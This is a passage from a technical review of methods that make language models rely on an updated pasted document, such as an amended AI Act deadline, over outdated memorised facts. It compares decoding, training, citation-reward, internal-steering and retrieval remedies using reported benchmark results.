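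We can reuse the invented scores for "August" and "December" from the earlier example, and assume that without the Act they would be 4.0 and 0, with *a* set to 0.5.

| Word | With the Act | Without the Act | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August (old) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 × 3.0 − 0.5 × 4.0 = 2.5 |
| December (new) | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 0 = 3.75 |

The new date's probability rises from 38% to 78%, making it the most likely answer. Any value of a above about 0.14 would put it ahead.

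The same step can produce a wrong answer when the model needs to rely on memory. Suppose the officer next asks who was president of the European Commission when the EU adopted the Act. The pasted text doesn't give that name, but it includes the signature of the European Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola. If "Ursula" (von der Leyen, the right answer) has the same scores as "August" did, and "Roberta" has the same scores as "December" did, the adjustment makes the model answer "Roberta". The formula uses only the scores, so it can't distinguish an outdated memory from one that the question requires.

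Shi and colleagues tested the method on swapped-name passages of the kind Longpre and colleagues introduced, with the parameter *a* set to 1. LLaMA-30B gave the name in the passage 37.7% of the time, up from 9.6% without the method, and improved from 23.8% to 34.0% on the original passages. But this version of LLaMA had no instruction tuning and made little use of any passage to begin with. FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, gained much less on the swapped names (73.0% to 77.1%) and lost 3 points on the originals. Today's chatbots are instruction-tuned, so FLAN-T5's results are probably the better guide.

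*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test with much less favourable results. The test first identified which facts each of four models had memorised correctly and which it had wrong. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched exactly when the model's memory was wrong and the document was right, as would happen after an amendment. The last column shows the paper's own method, adaptive regime routing.

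| Model | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware, a = 1 | Adaptive routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5 | 21.8 | 75.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.3 | 70.5 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5 | 25.8 | 85.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.5 | 66.0 | 84.3 |

Context-aware decoding made all four models worse at the task it was designed for. It mostly damaged the form of the answers. Llama 3 kept writing after the right answer, which an exact-match score counts as an error, so its real loss is smaller than the score suggests. Qwen stopped too early and wrote "Greenland" for "Greenland shark". Mistral sometimes produced only rows of underscores. Such damage can occur even when the document and the model's memory agree, and *CoCoA* (2025) criticises the use of a fixed strength for over-correcting in that case. But CoCoA's own method, which adjusts the strength for each word, also did worse than ordinary decoding in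 this test.

When the models' memory was right and the document was wrong, ordinary decoding scored only 1 to 5%. Context-aware decoding lowered the scores of all four models to below 1%, a small drop because they were already low.

Adaptive routing shifts the answer towards the document when the model is more confident with it than without it, and towards memory otherwise. This raised scores to between 16 and 33% when the document was wrong. Jiang and colleagues report that scores don't suffer when the document is right, but the table shows losses of 2 to 4 points for three of the four models. Confidence is also a poor sign of which date is current when years of commentary have repeated the old one, so the rule would fail in the officer's example. "August" is the model's most probable word even with the Act, but its probability is 62% with the Act and 98% without it. The rule would therefore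 shift towards memory and raise the 62% to about 75%.

Both methods need the model's scores for every possible word, with and without the document, so they can't work through a commercial interface that returns only text.

### Training on documents that contradict memory

Since ordinary training documents rarely contradict a model's memory, a common remedy is to add some that do.

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) created 10,000 questions from Wikidata facts, with passages written by GPT-4o. Some passages contradicted the real fact, while others required several steps of reasoning or mixed in unrelated text. The model had to write a full answer and then a short one. It earned one reward if the short answer matched the passage, and another if the model could find the right short answer when given the full answer in place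 of the passage.

On ConFiQA, a set of questions about altered documents, this training raised Llama 3 8B's exact matches from 49.2% to 73.5%. The model kept its ability to answer factual questions without a document. The contradictions accounted for only part of the gain. When Si and colleagues replaced the contradicting passages with factual ones, the average on short-answer tasks fell from 67.7% to 62.6%, still far above the 36.3% before training. Some of the improvement evidently came from the model learning to answer in fewer words. On the unaltered version of ConFiQA, exact matches rose from 11% to 83%, while the share of replies that contained the right answer rose only from 59% to 85%.

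The side effects depend on the training method. Fine-tuning the same model on the same 10,000 examples brought its ConFiQA score to 65.1%, but lowered its exact-match rate on more realistic search results from 31.1% to 19.2%. The reinforcement learning method raised the exact-match rate to 40.9%. A simpler reward for correct short answers trained the model to copy fragments of the passage even when it should have written a full reply.

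Training can also make the problem worse while improving accuracy. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes answers and a larger teacher model guides each word. The small model was Qwen3-4B, and the questions were about scientific papers. After training, they changed one fact in each paper, along with every mention that depended on it, and asked the questions again. The last column shows how often the model kept an answer that had been right before the edit.

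| Training | Correct, original paper | Correct, edited paper | Kept the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| Ordinary distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| Distillation on paired papers | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| Distillation, teacher sees the key passage | 60.6% | 52.6% | 14.8% |

Ordinary distillation looks like an improvement if one tests only the original papers. Old answers rose by about 5 points where the untrained model favored the original answer least, and 20 points where it favored it most. That is worrying for a date as widely repeated as August 2026.

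Xu and colleagues' remedy gives the model two versions of each paper that support different answers to the same question. This undid much of the damage, but the model still kept old answers more often than it had before training. Marking the decisive passage for the teacher worked better on every measure in the table. Someone has to find that passage in each training document, which takes real work, but users don't need to mark anything afterwards.

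Contradictory passages for training are easy to produce. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) used a program to swap names, dates and numbers in existing passages, which produced 99,094 examples in about five and a half hours on one ordinary computer. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses ConFiQA's ready-made contradictions in training for a similar purpose. But one of the *Faithfulness-QA* passages places the actor David Soul's birth in "Amritsar, Illinois", and a model rewarded for accepting that may learn to accept almost anything. Training on real amendments, with the old and new texts side by side, would avoid this, but there are far fewer of them.

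*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) trains a model to do the opposite, rewarding it for relying on its memory when documents are misleading. It reports a 22.89% advantage over other methods on altered documents and no loss when the documents were fully accurate. Si and colleagues, by contrast, count following an altered document as a success. Neither result shows how to make a model accept the July amendment and reject a forged one.

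### Rewarding better citations

Khan and Bhuyan found that rewarding only the final answer left citations about as unfaithful as before. *DR Tulu* (2025) adds a reward for the citations themselves. A judge model gives a claim 1 point if the cited text fully supports it, 0.5 if the support is partial and 0 if there is none. An uncited claim gets a point only if it needs no citation. This should discourage a model from citing point (c) for an August start. But a model that recalls the right date and then finds a matching sentence still gets full marks, because the judge checks only whether the citation is correct, not whether it is faithful.

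Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, come closer to rewarding faithfulness. They check whether the model needed the cited sentences to make its statement:

reward = log P(statement | cited sentences only) − log P(statement | everything except them)

Suppose the chatbot gives the December 2027 date and cites point (c). If it read the date there, its probability of generating the statement might be 60% with point (c) alone and 10% without it, which gives a reward of log 6, or about 1.8. If it recalled the date, the probability might be 60% either way, and the reward would be 0.

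The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter model propose up to ten citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model on these choices and repeated the selection. Its average citation score rose from 73.8 to 79.1 out of 100. GPT-4o scored the citations by judging whether the cited sentences supported the statements, so the gain is in correctness. The effect on faithfulness remains unmeasured.

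The method also never changes the statement. If the chatbot has written that the high-risk duties begin in August 2026, the best-scoring citation may well be the general rule in Article 113, because that rule makes the chatbot more likely to write "August 2026". The officer would then get an outdated date with a more convincing citation.

### Changing the model's internal signals

Interventions on attention heads can have large effects, but Jin and colleagues' large shift was towards memorised answers. The effects are also unstable, because a head that supports the document's answer in one wording can work against it in another. Li and colleagues therefore propose a two-step intervention, which Sun and colleagues describe as focusing on one type of head at a time. Heads chosen using short test sentences may not behave the same way with a statute.

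Steering a model's internal vectors has been similarly erratic. Bae and colleagues tried to steer Llama 3 models towards the statement in the prompt when they had not followed it. On questions about capital cities, this worked in 24% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model but only 1% for the 8-billion-parameter one. On questions about Olympic champions, it worked in 24% of cases for the larger model and 20% for the smaller one, though the 20% probably rests on only a handful of cases because the smaller model had already followed nearly all the statements.

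A less invasive approach is to train a small addition to the prompt and leave the model unchanged. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, put 20 trained vectors in front of the text, along with signals about how well the document fits the question, whether it seems factually consistent and whether the model could answer alone. Compared with ordinary prompting, misleading documents overrode the model 29.3 percentage points less often, and a measure of how well documents filled gaps in the model's knowledge rose by 21.4 points. The addition is small, at 0.3% of the model's parameters. But these signals may not distinguish a genuine amendment from a plausible forgery, since both contradict what the model knows.

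All of these methods require access to the model's internals, which users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't have.

### Version labels and effective dates

Operators can do more with the documents. Besides searching by version, as VersionRAG does, they can record when each text applies.

Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, attaches a period of validity to each stored passage and ranks passages by

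0.35 × similarity + 0.25 × freshness + 0.25 × confidence + 0.15 × links to other passages

On a synthetic set of company policies, the share of stale answers fell from 35.0% to 13.3%. But the test had only 138 questions, and Xu designed both the test and the system.

The freshness score, though sensible in general, can also work badly for legal texts. An expired passage gets a fixed score of 0.05. A valid one starts at 1 and loses half its score every 30 days, so it also reaches 0.05 after about 130 days. If the system counts from the day the July amendment entered into force, the amended AI Act would lose its freshness advantage over the original in early December 2026, a year before the Annex III duties begin. Other parts of the system mark replaced passages as deprecated, which may prevent the mistake. Still, a law remains in force until someone changes it, so an operator should rank legal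 texts by effective date rather than age.

### Exact quotations and value checks

A citation feature can prevent invented quotations if software, not the model, supplies the quoted text. Chuang and colleagues number every sentence of the document and have the model cite by number. A program can then look up the cited sentence and display it word for word. This rules out a quotation that mixes the new wording of Article 113 with an old date. It also saves the officer from searching a long article for the supposed support.

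The model can still write a stale date in its own words and attach the number of a genuine sentence. A simple program can catch many of these errors:

1. Find every date and number in the answer.
2. Look for each one in the sentence that the answer cites for it.
3. Show a warning if it isn't there.

Checking only the cited sentence prevents the program from accepting an answer just because the old date appears elsewhere in Article 113. If the chatbot gives 2 August 2026 for high-risk systems and cites point (c), the program warns the officer. If the chatbot cites the general rule instead, the answer passes, but the officer can see that the displayed sentence doesn't mention high-risk systems.

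This check takes very little computation, and unlike a second model it has no memorised date of its own. It needs rules for different date formats to avoid false alarms, and it will still flag a correct answer such as "sixteen months later than planned" because the number isn't in the text. It also can't detect when a correct date came from memory.

### What the tests cover and who can use the remedies

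Researchers have tested the prompt and search remedies on some real changes, but they have tested the training and decoding methods mostly on invented ones.

| Remedy | Evidence | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only the document | Real reversals of rules, and invented facts | Any user |
| Date in the question, or end date of the old rule | Real changes | Any user |
| Repeating the passage | Sources that disagree, but not dated updates | Any user |
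| Quoting before answering | Indirect, from copying tasks | Any user |
| Context-aware decoding | Mostly invented substitutions | Anyone with access to the model's word scores |
| Training on contradictions | Invented facts and edits | Anyone who can train the model |
| Rewards for citations | Ordinary documents without conflicts | Anyone who can train the model |
| Switching off heads or steering | Invented facts | Anyone with access to the model's internals |
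| Version labels in search | Real software versions and synthetic policies | The operator of the search system |
| Value check | Invented dates | Anyone with the answer and the document |

Even the tests on real changes leave gaps. Lam and Anh tested putting the date in the question but supplied no document, so they measured whether the date helps a model recall the newer fact, not whether it helps the model accept one from a pasted text. Ahmed and colleagues used single sentences, which are much easier to follow than a statute. An operator could cheaply fill part of this gap by running the 200-question test on the AI Act with and without a remedy. Adding a forged amendment would also show how much more likely the model is to accept false text when the remedy is used.
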